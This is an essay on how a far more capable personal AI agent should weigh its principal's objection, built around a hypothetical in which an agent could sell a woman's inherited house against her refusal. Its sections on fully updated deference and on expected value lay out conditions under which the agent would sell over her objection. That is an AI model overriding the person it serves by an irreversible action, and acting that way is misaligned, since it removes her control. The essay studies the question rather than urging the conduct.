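# Contesting a far more capable AI agent's account of what its principal would want

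## The disagreement between a person and an agent that predicts her better

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person. It reads her mail, keeps her accounts, books and buys things, and settles small matters without asking, so it needs a model of what she wants. When the model is wrong, she can usually correct it by saying so, because she knows her own mind better than the agent does. But the agent may come to predict her better than she can predict herself, including what she would conclude after long thought. It is then unclear how much her disagreement with the agent should count, and how she could find out which of them is right.

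In a hypothetical case, Mara owns the house her parents left her, two hours from where she lives. Her agent manages her property and has authority to accept an offer in her name. A buyer who intends to pull the house down offers a good price and wants an answer by Friday. Once the agent accepts, nobody can undo the sale. The agent tells Mara that she would want to sell if she reflected on it, and it gives its reasons: she has put off the roof repairs three winters running, the money would let her leave a job she complains about to everyone, and in her messages she calls the house a duty far more often than a pleasure. Mara reads the agent's reasons and says no.

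Mara is the *principal*, the person the agent acts for. The *agent* is a personal AI system that acts only for her. (Developers sometimes use "principal" more broadly. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the "principals" include Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude, as well as the users.) The agent's *account* is what it says about Mara's *reflective wishes*, together with the reasons it gives. Her reflective wishes are what she would want after more information and careful thought. Her "no" is an *objection*, a statement that the account, or an action based on it, is wrong.

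*Contestation* is a procedure in which Mara can object, someone or something examines and answers her objection, and the result can change what happens. If she types "no", gets a polite reply and finds on Friday that the agent has sold the house, her objection doesn't count as contestation. The *capability gap* is how far the agent exceeds Mara in knowledge, reasoning and prediction, including prediction of Mara herself.

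Mara and her agent can disagree even when both act in good faith and the agent has no commission or second client to influence it. Economists have long studied the "principal–agent problem", in which an employee or contractor has his own desires and the employer must find incentives to keep him honest. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with AI, where they think the misalignment comes entirely from what the machine does not know about the person's goals. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) traces a similar problem to the people giving the instructions, who cannot fully articulate their preferences. Mara may still have trouble confirming that her agent is acting in good faith.

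Many personal agents would never have this disagreement with Mara, because they would serve something other than her reflective wishes. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes several things an agent might serve. An agent that follows Mara's instructions leaves the house alone. One that follows her revealed preferences has to infer them from conflicting behaviour, since she pays the taxes on the house but neglects the roof. One that follows her interests does what is objectively best for her, whatever she would think of it. The agent's account instead concerns what Gabriel calls her informed preferences, meaning what she would want the agent to do if she were rational and informed. The agent is therefore claiming to know what Mara herself would say under conditions that do not currently hold, rather than what is good for her.

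That claim also goes beyond imitation. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for persistent personal agents, requires that an agent "make decisions as the user would". An agent that met this standard literally would turn the offer down, because Mara does. An agent has reason to recommend the sale only if it goes by what she would decide after more thought rather than what she decides now.

### Three stages of the gap

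Suppose first that the agent has worked for Mara for a month. It has the survey, the tax bills and the recent sale prices on the street, but it knows very little about her. Its account of what she would want is a guess based on what people in her position tend to want. When she says no, the agent learns something new about her and should revise its guess.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation formally. A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, determined by a hidden quantity, θ. The human observes θ before the first move, while the robot starts with a probability distribution over its possible values and narrows it by watching what the human does. The model assumes that the person knows her own goals better than the robot does, and the robot's readiness to learn from her follows from that assumption. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And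 Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an informal example. A babysitting robot expects to take the children to the park on Saturday, but the park is on fire, and their mother is barricading the door and screaming at the robot to stop. A robot that is trying to learn what she wants treats the screaming as information and stays in.

Today's agents mostly belong at this first stage. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone on someone's behalf, separates carrying out the steps of a task from making the decisions that depend on who the user is, and the agents are weak at the second. An agent can still have an account of someone it barely knows. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) describes an agent that picks a $91 economy ticket when it knows nothing about the user. With access to the user's inbox, it finds three emails about finance, infers that this person would pay more for a seat,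 and recommends a $601 business-class ticket. Nobody had told it the user's net worth or asked it to take wealth into account.

After several years with Mara, the agent knows about as much about her as she does, though not the same things. It has every message she has sent about the house, including the ones she has forgotten, while she knows what it was like to stand in the kitchen last spring, which she described to no one. A disagreement at this second stage resembles one with a sister who has known her all her life. Either of them could have overlooked something, so it is worth taking the time to talk it through. Her "no" should shift the agent's view somewhat, and the agent's reasons should shift hers somewhat.

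At the third stage, the agent predicts Mara far better than she predicts herself. On Monday, before mentioning the offer, it records a forecast that she will refuse within the hour, bring up her father's workshop, and be less sure by Thursday. The first two predictions come true. The agent also explains that she refused because selling feels to her like abandoning her father, and it says this feeling passes in people like her.

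The agent had forecast Mara's "no", so it learns little from hearing it. It can also explain the "no", which gives it a reason to set it aside. If Mara protests that she is being explained away, the agent may have forecast that too. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the general case, in which an AI that defers to people because they know something it does not will have no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can from them.

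At the third stage, an agent that is right about Mara and one that is confidently wrong look much the same to her. Each offers a fluent account that already includes her refusal. Astral Codex Ten distinguishes between building an AI so good that nobody would wish to stop it and building one that people can stop when it goes wrong. Someone who argues that the agent knows what Mara would want, and that her objection is therefore only an obstacle, is assuming that she has the first kind. The Monday forecast shows that the agent can predict what Mara will say this week. Whether it can predict what she would want after careful thought is harder to check, because nobody has seen what she would conclude.

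### Three questions about one "no"

Mara's refusal raises three questions that are easy to run together.

One question is whether her objection is evidence that the agent's account is wrong. The objection's *evidential weight* is how far it should shift the agent's belief about this. That weight is plainly large at the first stage, but it looks small at the third, because by then the agent expected her to say "no" whether or not the account was correct.

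A separate question is whether Mara's objection binds the agent for reasons other than its value as evidence. If a stranger with perfect insight into her character sold her house over her refusal, few people would accept the insight as a defence. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) takes a similar position on software, saying that even an agent that foresees the results of a design choice more accurately than the engineers do may lack the right to make that choice. On that view, people should keep the same authority as agents grow more capable, and exercising it should take less effort. Anthropic's document similarly asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide things within her own life and purview, and to voice disagreement and then do as she wishes. It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. These are statements of position (the software paper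 labels its own as opinion), and someone who thinks Mara is about to make a serious mistake will want the reasons behind them.

Mara may want to know whether she would regret keeping the house, not just to win the argument. To test the account, she would need at least to see what the agent relied on and find out whether different evidence would have changed its conclusion. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) notes that users of commercial AI systems are often unaware of how much those systems store about them, so she may not be able to do even the first. Telling her that the agent has tailored its case to her would not be enough either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) points out that knowing advice is personalised does not give people the means to examine, resist or redirect the personalisation.

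A person can have the authority to decide without being right about what she wants. If Mara sighs as she passes an estate agent's window, the sigh is evidence about what she wants, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act. A *veto*, the power to stop an action without having to show that it is wrong, would give her the authority to block the sale on Friday, but it wouldn't test the agent's account, so she might never learn whether she had been right to block it.

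A common mistake in such cases is to treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. "The agent knew she would refuse, so there was no point in asking her" uses evidence about what she would say to settle whether the agent had the authority to act without asking. A designer makes a different mistake by concluding that users are in control because they have a cancel button. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes a similar point, warning that keeping the final choice over what an assistant produces does not by itself establish control over the action. Mara's failure to refute the agent's account is also weak evidence that the account is true if the agent argues far better than she does, because she would probably fail to refute a false account too. It might be reasonable evidence if they argued equally well.

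The capability gap affects each question differently. As it widens, Mara's objection seems to count for less as evidence, and the agent's account gets harder to test because it contains more that she cannot follow. Her authority over the house does not obviously change. Whether it should is disputed, but predicting her better does not, on its face, give the agent that authority.

### Where the question comes from

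Three lines of work lead to Mara's problem, and none of them began with a personal agent and a house.

The oldest is about what an AI should serve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more and thought faster, an idea known as extrapolated volition. The essay contains the conflict in Mara's case. Yudkowsky holds that between friends, a person who has heard the argument and still disagrees has the final say, because people are bad at working out what others would want if they knew more, and are too ready to interfere for other people's own good. He declines to extend this rule to machines far more capable than a friend. He thinks a genie that warned a man about a fatal wish and then granted it would not be helping him.

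Later work has brought the idea closer to ordinary assistants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are an inadequate guide, since they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (people learn to want less when they have had little). In *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), Fulay, Zhu and colleagues ask whether an AI representative should be a delegate, who does what the people he represents would do, or a trustee, who uses his own judgment about what is best for them. The distinction comes from the theory of political representation, and Edmund Burke took the trustee's side when he addressed the electors of Bristol in 1774. Fulay and colleagues connect the trustee with extrapolated volition. Mara's agent doesn't fit neatly into either role, because it uses its own judgment as a trustee would but defends the result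 as a delegate would, as what she herself would choose.

A second line of work models assistants that learn what people want as they go. It includes the game devised by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and the off-switch game, a small model of when a machine would let a person turn it off. These models give the most exact account of why a person's objection should change what a machine does. They also show when an objection would no longer have that effect, which is how the worry about fully updated deference arose.

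The third is research on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods intended to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a stronger system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions that show how the term's emphasis has shifted. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 defined the problem as making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues in 2022 defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones, including debate, in which capable systems argue against each other. Researchers in this field already speak of a capability gap, which in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) is the gap between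 a possibly misaligned model and its overseer.

Mara's case differs from the usual use of these methods, though she too is a weaker judge supervising a stronger system. The judge usually evaluates something outside herself, such as a piece of code or a proof, and what the system knows about her is irrelevant. Here the disputed claim is about Mara. The agent's advantage over her includes knowing how she judges, and it can also predict her final verdict.

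## What the agent's account claims, and how well each side can know it

When the agent tells Mara "You would want to sell if you reflected on it" and gives its reasons, it makes at least four claims, and its greater capability helps more with some than with others. The agent may know far more than Mara about the price of roofing but be no better placed than she is to say what should count as reflecting.

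### Four claims in one account

Part of the agent's account is about the world. The agent claims that the roof needs replacing, that the offer is higher than anything else on the street has fetched, and that the money would cover Mara's rent for two years if she left her job. Whether these claims are true doesn't depend on her opinion, and a more capable agent will usually know more about them than she does. A surveyor who has never met her can check the roof. If she refuses the offer because she wrongly thinks the roof will last another ten years, she has made an ordinary mistake, and pointing it out is part of the agent's job.

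Another part of the account forecasts Mara's reactions. The agent predicted that she would refuse within the hour and be less sure by Thursday, and it may also predict that she would feel relieved six months after a sale. It has years of her messages to learn from, and it can build a track record because forecasts can be checked against what happens. But the most important forecasts may never be tested. If Mara keeps the house, nobody finds out whether selling would have relieved her. If she wishes in February that she had sold, that may mean she chose wrongly, or it may just be a reaction to a burst pipe.

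The agent also interprets what Mara values. It says that the house is more a duty to her than a pleasure, and that she refused because selling feels like abandoning her father. It is harder to say what would make these claims true. A woman who calls her Sunday visits to an aunt a duty might be complaining about them, or explaining why she never misses one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and criticises the habit of inferring preferences more or less directly from choices. In the model that AI researchers most often use, Boltzmann rationality, the probability that someone makes a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the value they can expect from the choice and β is how reliably they pick the better option. An agent using this model would take three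 winters of unrepaired roof as a sign either that Mara sets a low value on the house or that she values it but chooses badly (a low β), and her behaviour alone can't show which. The model also has no term for her reason, which might be that she can't bear to have builders in her father's workshop.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that some of a person's values may not be measurable on a common scale. Mara may never have weighed the workshop against leaving her job. If so, there is not yet a rate at which she would trade one for the other, and an agent that gives one has made it up, however much data it has. On questions of interpretation, the agent has a better memory than Mara and can compare her with more people. But Mara knows what she meant by "duty", and if nobody has weighed the two options yet, she is the one who has to do it.

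The remaining claim is about what counts as having "reflected". Mara could reflect for a weekend or a year, alone or with her brother, at her desk or in the kitchen of the house, and she might reach different answers. When the agent says what she would want on reflection, it has picked one of these processes, usually without saying so. The agent can be right or wrong about facts, forecasts and interpretations, but it isn't obvious that there is a right choice of process.

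### The fully informed self

Philosophers met this difficulty when they tried to define what is good for a person. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by Connie Rosati, summarises one answer, known as *full-information theories*. These theories hold, roughly, that a person's good consists of whatever she would choose for her own life once she knew all the facts about her situation and could vividly imagine each way that life might go. Everyday cases make the idea attractive. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, observes that however thirsty he was, he would stop wanting the liquid in a glass if he learned that it was poison, and that this change seems obviously for the better. Gabriel distinguishes a person's interests from her informed preferences as things an agent might serve. Full-information theories define her interests by her informed preferences, so if these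 theories are right, an agent that knows what an informed Mara would want also knows what is good for her.

Peter Railton refines this account in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The informed self can want something for the uninformed one that he wouldn't choose for himself. A Mara who had already been through the sale and got over it might no longer care about the house, but still advise the present Mara, who has the grieving ahead of her, to wait a year. An agent that simulated the informed Mara and copied her indifference would get her advice wrong.

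The first problem is what full information would do to Mara. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), takes knowledge of a possible life to include what it is like to live it, and asks how one person could have that knowledge of several lives. If she lived them in turn, she would bring her experience of the earlier lives to the later ones. If she forgot each before starting the next, she would still have to recall them all at the end and compare them from a position that belongs to none of them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying complaint, that the limitations the theory idealises away help to shape our capacity to value things as we do. The kitchen matters to Mara partly because she had one childhood and it happened there. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, the article that Norlin reviewed, calls the standpoint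 the theory needs a "birds-eye" view, which would have to include every point of view a person would have in all those lives.

Rosati also questions the authority of a hypothetical self. On her view, a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and a hypothetical self's wishes may not. If the fully informed Mara has lost her attachment to her parents in the process, the present Mara can fairly ask why that woman's opinion should count for more than a stranger's. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for the view that nothing can be good for a person in itself unless she is capable of caring about it, and finds that none of them succeeds. If Sarch is right, an agent might defend the sale as good for Mara even though she could never care about what it brings. But Mara's agent claims that she would *want* to sell, and that depends on what she is able to care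 about, whether or not Sarch is right about her good.

*Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) reports James Griffin's claim that reasonable desires follow what is valuable or good rather than determine it. On this view, capability might help the agent more. Mara would be reflecting to find out whether keeping the house is worthwhile, and she could get the answer wrong. An agent could in principle judge this better than she does, but it would need an argument about what makes keeping a house worthwhile, which predictions about Mara would not provide.

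### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky approached the same idea as an engineering problem. In his example, Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. To act on Fred's volition, an AI needs a procedure that works out what he would want from what it knows about him. A procedure may not do this even if it is described as doing so. Yudkowsky remarks that he could give the same description to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves.

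He offers three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the volition is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself. Mara's volition is muddled if she would mourn the house after selling it but resent it if she kept it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument first, and at long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Fred's volition in the diamond example is at short distance. Mara has read the agent's reasons and still says no, so either the agent explained itself badly or the wish it attributes to her is at a greater distance than Fred's.

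Yudkowsky was writing about an AI acting for all of humankind, but some of his precautions carry over to one person. He wants distance and spread to weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that", so that a remote future self could more easily stop a person from doing something regrettable than push her into something she doesn't understand. This seems to favor keeping the house, but the rule depends on which option counts as the intervention, and the agent could rephrase its advice to sell as a warning that she will regret keeping the house. Selling is the better candidate for the intervention because she can't undo it, whereas if she keeps the house she loses this buyer but can look for another. Yudkowsky adds that when spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess; a personal agent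 could call Mara.

### When the order of reflection changes the answer

Suppose Mara takes a month to think about whether to sell the house. In one version, she starts with the figures. She works out what the house costs her each year, pictures herself out of the job, and drives up on the last weekend to say goodbye. By then she sees the house as something she is about to leave, and she sells it. In another version, she starts with the visit. She spends a weekend clearing the workshop, enjoys it, and begins to think of letting the room to a joiner. When she gets to the figures, she reads them as the cost of a plan, and she keeps the house. She has seen the same rooms and figures in both versions, and nobody could point to a mistake in either.

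The order in which someone receives evidence needn't affect their beliefs about facts. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule on a survey and then on the sale prices ends up with the same probability as if they had taken them in the other order. Mara's two months lead her to want different things because a step in her reflection can change what she cares about, and so how she responds to the next step. If F stands for working through the figures, V for the visit and m for Mara as she is now, nothing guarantees that V(F(m)) and F(V(m)) want the same thing. How often order changes what real people want is an empirical question, and for many wishes it surely makes no difference, as with Loeb, who finds the poison unappealing in whatever order he learns about it.

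An agent might perfectly predict what Mara would decide after any sequence of visits, figures and conversations. It would then know that she sells the house if she sees the figures first and keeps it if she visits first. But "what she would want on reflection" would still have two answers, because predicting her responses doesn't settle which order counts.

The agent could go by the majority and report that she sells in sixty orders out of a hundred. But someone has to decide which orders to list and how much weight to give each, and a list with more conversations with her brother would give a different total. The agent could instead predict the order she would in fact follow. That is a real forecast, but the order would depend on accidents such as a free weekend, and on the agent itself, which raised the subject by sending her an offer and a list of costs. An agent that controls what she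 looks at first can partly choose the answer it claims to have predicted.

The most promising reply is to ask which order Mara herself would choose. Yudkowsky's proposal includes this step, since it extrapolates people's wishes in the way they would wish. If every sensible way of putting the question to Mara led to the same order, prediction would settle the matter on terms she accepts. But her answer might depend on what she has just seen. She may think the figures should come first if she has just been looking at the spreadsheet, but that nobody should look at a figure until she has been to the house if she has just come from the workshop. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions of what a person wants may lead to different self-consistent definitions, though he allows that they may all converge. Where they don't, somebody has to pick the starting point. An agent can tell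 Mara where each one leads, and she would be foolish to ignore that, but no further prediction would pick one for her.

In such a case the agent would do better to report the range. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) proposes a similar standard for AI copies of people, that a faithful copy should match the distribution of a person's possible responses rather than one path through them. The preprint is conceptual and doesn't test the standard, but Mara's agent could apply it by telling her that she would probably sell the house if she started by thinking about the money and probably keep it if she started by thinking about the place. In a later remark, Yudkowsky gives similar advice for an extrapolation that could settle on several different answers. He says the AI should keep the acceptable options open and not try to choose between them itself.

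### How well people know themselves

Even an agent that can't choose the process might know Mara better than she knows herself in every other respect. One reason to expect this is that people know themselves less well than they think.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects experiments in which people were wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In one, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but none gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. In another, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to give a related answer later, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent (20% against 10%, averaged over several such cues). They explained that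 Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories about why anyone would act that way, which an onlooker could supply just as well.

This should make Mara equally cautious about her own explanation of her refusal and the agent's. "Selling feels to her like abandoning her father" is the kind of theory that an onlooker would find plausible. Nisbett and Wilson accepted, however, that a person knows more than an observer about her own emotions, evaluations and plans, so their evidence bears more on Mara's account of *why* she wants to keep the house than on whether she wants to.

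In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but on three of these he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of the switched trials, and in no more than 26% when counting those who later said they had suspected something. The others mostly gave reasons for a choice they had not made; one man praised the earrings of a woman he had rejected.

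When a choice matters to someone, they are less likely to notice a switch in their reason for it than a switch in what they chose. Choices between strangers' faces, made in a few seconds, matter little to the people who make them, but anyone would notice that the house they had decided to keep now belonged to someone else. If the agent gave Mara a wrong explanation of something she did last year, though, she might sincerely accept it, so her agreement would be poor evidence that the agent had understood her.

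Outsiders have blind spots too. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire compared 165 people's ratings of themselves with ratings of each person by four friends and up to four strangers, and checked them against behaviour in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to neuroticism, such as anxiety, which others can't easily see. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity, where a person has a stake in thinking well of herself. Everyone judged traits like talkativeness about equally well. If agents resemble friends in this way, which nobody has shown, Mara's agent might be right that she is bad at looking after a house and wrong about how much losing it would distress her.

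### How well machines predict people

An agent's advantage would have to come from data and skill that no friend has, and researchers have begun to measure how much these help. Park, Zou and colleagues revised their 2024 study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, in November 2026 with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the participants also filled in surveys. The model then predicted how each person would answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers attitudes to topics such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld that person's answers to the questions being tested, and asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later.

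| How the answer was predicted | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

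Predictions based on someone's age, sex, race and politics were barely more accurate than giving everybody the most common answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, and fine-tuning raised this to nearly four fifths, which is impressive for two hours of talk and a questionnaire. More talk may add little, since removing a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Mara's agent has years of her messages, but on this evidence the later years may add much less than the first few months.

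The last row of the table measures how consistently people answer the same question when asked again. It isn't a limit on how well an agent can predict them, or a measure of how well they know themselves. Suppose Mara gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Two independent answers from her would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but anyone who always predicted her usual answer would be right 90% of the time. An agent could therefore beat 79.5% without knowing anything about Mara that she doesn't know. To find out which of them predicts her better, someone would have to ask her to predict her own answers too, which a retest doesn't do.

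Two hours of self-description, however, did not help the model predict what a person would do with money. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games with real payments, in which they could share money, trust a partner or cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for the simulation built from demographics and 0.29 for the one built from interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves without capturing how that turns into behaviour under different incentives. Selling a family house is closer to the games than to a survey question, although it is not much like either.

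Past choices may be a better guide than self-description. In the experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, run between February and April 2026, 267 people chose between pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. An agent given a person's 13 earlier choices predicted 74% of their new ones, and an agent given their written instructions predicted 71%. Two well-chosen past choices predicted as well as the instructions did. Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. When one agent was better, 56% picked it, which is not reliably different from chance. This is evidence against assuming that Mara could tell from experience which version of an agent understands her.

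It is also only modest evidence that a machine understands a person deeply. An agent with no information about the participant got 65%, because many of the choices had an answer that most people would give. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices got 75%. The two kinds of agent disagreed about a quarter of the time. On those questions, an agent with both the choices and the instructions followed the instructions 67% of the time if it ran on Claude and 49% if it ran on GPT-5.4. How much weight Mara's agent gives her instructions over her past choices may therefore depend partly on which company trained it.

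Some studies find that a model's predictions about a person barely depend on that person. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. GPT-4 looked accurate on openness to experience, with an average error of 0.50 on a five-point scale. But the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of the people and 0.2 for the most open quarter, because its guesses suited people who scored high. Two of the smaller models did slightly better than 0.50 without reading any posts. The models are old and the posts were short, so the results are little evidence about how accurate an agent of 2026 would be. Comparing errors across groups is still worth copying, because it shows that a low average error can hide a failure on the people who differ from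 the average.

Newer models show a milder form of the same weakness. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found that twins built from people's survey answers were 67.8% to 72.0% accurate over 17 tasks, depending on the model. Yet for most items the correlation between the twins' answers and their owners' was below 0.30, and for about half the tasks it was no better than a random baseline. The twins were good at predicting the usual answer but poor at predicting who would depart from it, as Mara did when she turned down a good offer for a house with a bad roof. Park and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. Their simulation from interviews and surveys matched the actual person more often than it matched a simulation of nobody in particular (73% against 64%), whereas the one built from demographics matched the simulation of nobody in particular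 more often.

The errors also tend to make people seem more calculating than they are. In a vaccine scenario that Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse, because they would rather let a harm happen than risk causing a smaller one. Among the twins for which they give figures, between 0.2% and 9.4% refused. In a test of sunk costs, where people tend to stick with something because of what they have already put into it, all but one of the models showed the opposite tendency. Park and colleagues found that their simulated players stayed closer to the choice that maximises earnings than real players did, and that interviews didn't correct this. A model with this fault will tend to predict that Mara is more calculating than she is. If it predicts that she will sell and she refuses, the agent can claim to have seen past her first reaction to what she would want on reflection. An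 ordinary prediction error would then look just like insight into her reflective wishes.

### What would show that the gap is large

None of these studies measures reflective wishes. The survey participants gave the answers they had on the day, and the lottery experiment took 27 minutes on average. The studies show that a model can predict many of a person's present answers nearly as well as her own answers on another occasion do, but that it is worse at predicting her behaviour and whatever is unusual about her. The agent at Mara's third stage, which predicts her far better than she predicts herself, is a projection from these results. Nobody has observed such an agent, but planning for one is reasonable given how fast the models are improving.

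In a fair test, Mara and the agent would each write down what they predict she will choose over the next year in matters she cares about. Both sets of predictions would stay sealed until the year ends, since people tend to adopt their agent's view once they have heard it. The agent would have to beat her clearly, and also beat a forecast of what most people like her would choose. It would have to do the same with other people, including those with unusual tastes. Success would show that the agent can forecast people's reactions better than they can themselves.

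Testing claims about reflective wishes takes a longer experiment. Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision such as Mara's, and record both the agent's prediction of what each person would conclude and the person's own. They could then give people several weeks, the relevant facts and others to talk to, randomly assigning some to start with the figures and some with the visit. If the agent's predictions were more accurate than people's own, and people reached much the same conclusions in either order, the agent's record would support a claim such as "you would want to sell if you reflected on it". If the conclusions changed with the order, the agent might have predicted every one correctly and still have no single answer to give Mara. The experiment could test only reflection that people can finish in the time allowed. No such record is available for claims about what Mara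 would want after years of thought, or as a wiser person than she is ever likely to become, and greater capability would not give the agent one.

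## How much evidence an objection gives a better-informed agent

Mara's "no" is evidence against the agent's account if she is more likely to say it when the account is wrong than when it is right. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how strong that evidence is, and it is simplest to use with odds. If the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its account is wrong, the odds of error are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. When Mara objects, the agent should multiply those odds by a *likelihood ratio*:

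odds of error after the "no" = odds of error before it × P("no" if the account is wrong) / P("no" if the account is right)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 10 multiplies them by ten. The rule doesn't depend on whether Mara or the agent is cleverer. The agent may know far more than Mara and still have to change its plans when she objects, if she objects more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

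### The sale in numbers

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that Mara would want to sell if she reflected on it. It expects her to object to 30% of its correct accounts, because she dislikes a machine telling her what she wants, and to 80% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7. Multiplying the prior odds of error, 1 to 19, by this ratio shows that her objection raises the chance that the agent is wrong from 5% to about 12%.

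The agent still thinks it is very probably right, so whether it should sell depends on what is at stake. Selling might be worth +10 if it is what Mara would want on reflection and −100 if it isn't, because nobody can undo the sale. Not selling is worth 0. Before she objects, the expected value of selling is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, so the agent should sell. After she objects, it is about −3.5, so the agent should not sell, even though it is still 88% confident that she is mistaken.

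An agent that started out 99% confident should still sell, because her "no" raises its chance of error only from 1% to 2.6%, and the sale is still worth about +7. With these scores, selling is worthwhile only if the odds of error are below 1 to 10. Her objection raises the odds above that limit if they started above 3 to 80, so the agent should sell over her objection only if its initial confidence was above 80/83, or about 96.4%. An agent that is 99% sure when its evidence justifies only 95% will therefore sell the house when it should not.

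The other numbers are open to dispute too. If the agent scored a wrong sale at −20, Mara's objection wouldn't stop it even at 95%. And to estimate how often she objects to correct accounts, it has to know which past accounts were correct, but it can rarely check this when they concern her reflective wishes. If it counts an account as correct whenever it is confident, it will record nearly all her past objections as mistakes and underestimate how much information her next one carries.

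### Objections the agent expected

At the third stage of the capability gap, the agent forecast Mara's refusal before she had heard of the offer. Suppose that, given everything it knows about her, it expects a refusal with 97% probability whether its account is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her refusal leaves the chance of error at 5%. In statistical terms, the agent's evidence *screens off* her objection, which means that someone who already has the evidence learns nothing more about the account from her objection. Similarly, when a patient protests at every filling, the protest doesn't help the dentist decide whether this filling is necessary.

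Even without perfect screening off, a confident forecast leaves little for the objection to add. If the agent gave probability q to a refusal, the chance of error after one can't be more than the earlier chance divided by q. An agent that was 97% sure of a refusal can go from 5% to 5.2% at most. (This assumes that its forecasts are well calibrated, so that things it calls 97% likely happen about 97% of the time.)

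Mara's reluctance may still be evidence even if the agent predicted it. Suppose the earlier agent, which expects objections to 30% of right accounts and 80% of wrong ones, works out from her messages that she is certain to refuse. If the messages are evidence about the account only because they reveal this, the agent should raise its chance of error to 12% as soon as it makes the forecast. The figure then stays at 12% when she refuses. An agent that ignores her reluctance before she speaks because she hasn't objected yet, and ignores it afterwards because it predicted the objection, never counts it. So when the agent says that it has already taken her objection into account, Mara can reasonably ask what its estimate was before it did so.

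The same skill at prediction makes a surprising objection stronger evidence. The agent also forecast that Mara would be less sure by Thursday. Suppose it knows that after sleeping on a matter for three nights, she still objects to 2% of right accounts and 60% of wrong ones. If she is as firm on Thursday as she was on Monday, the likelihood ratio is 30, and the chance that its account is wrong rises from 5% to about 61%. An agent that knew her less well would have learned less from her objection because it would have been less surprised by it.

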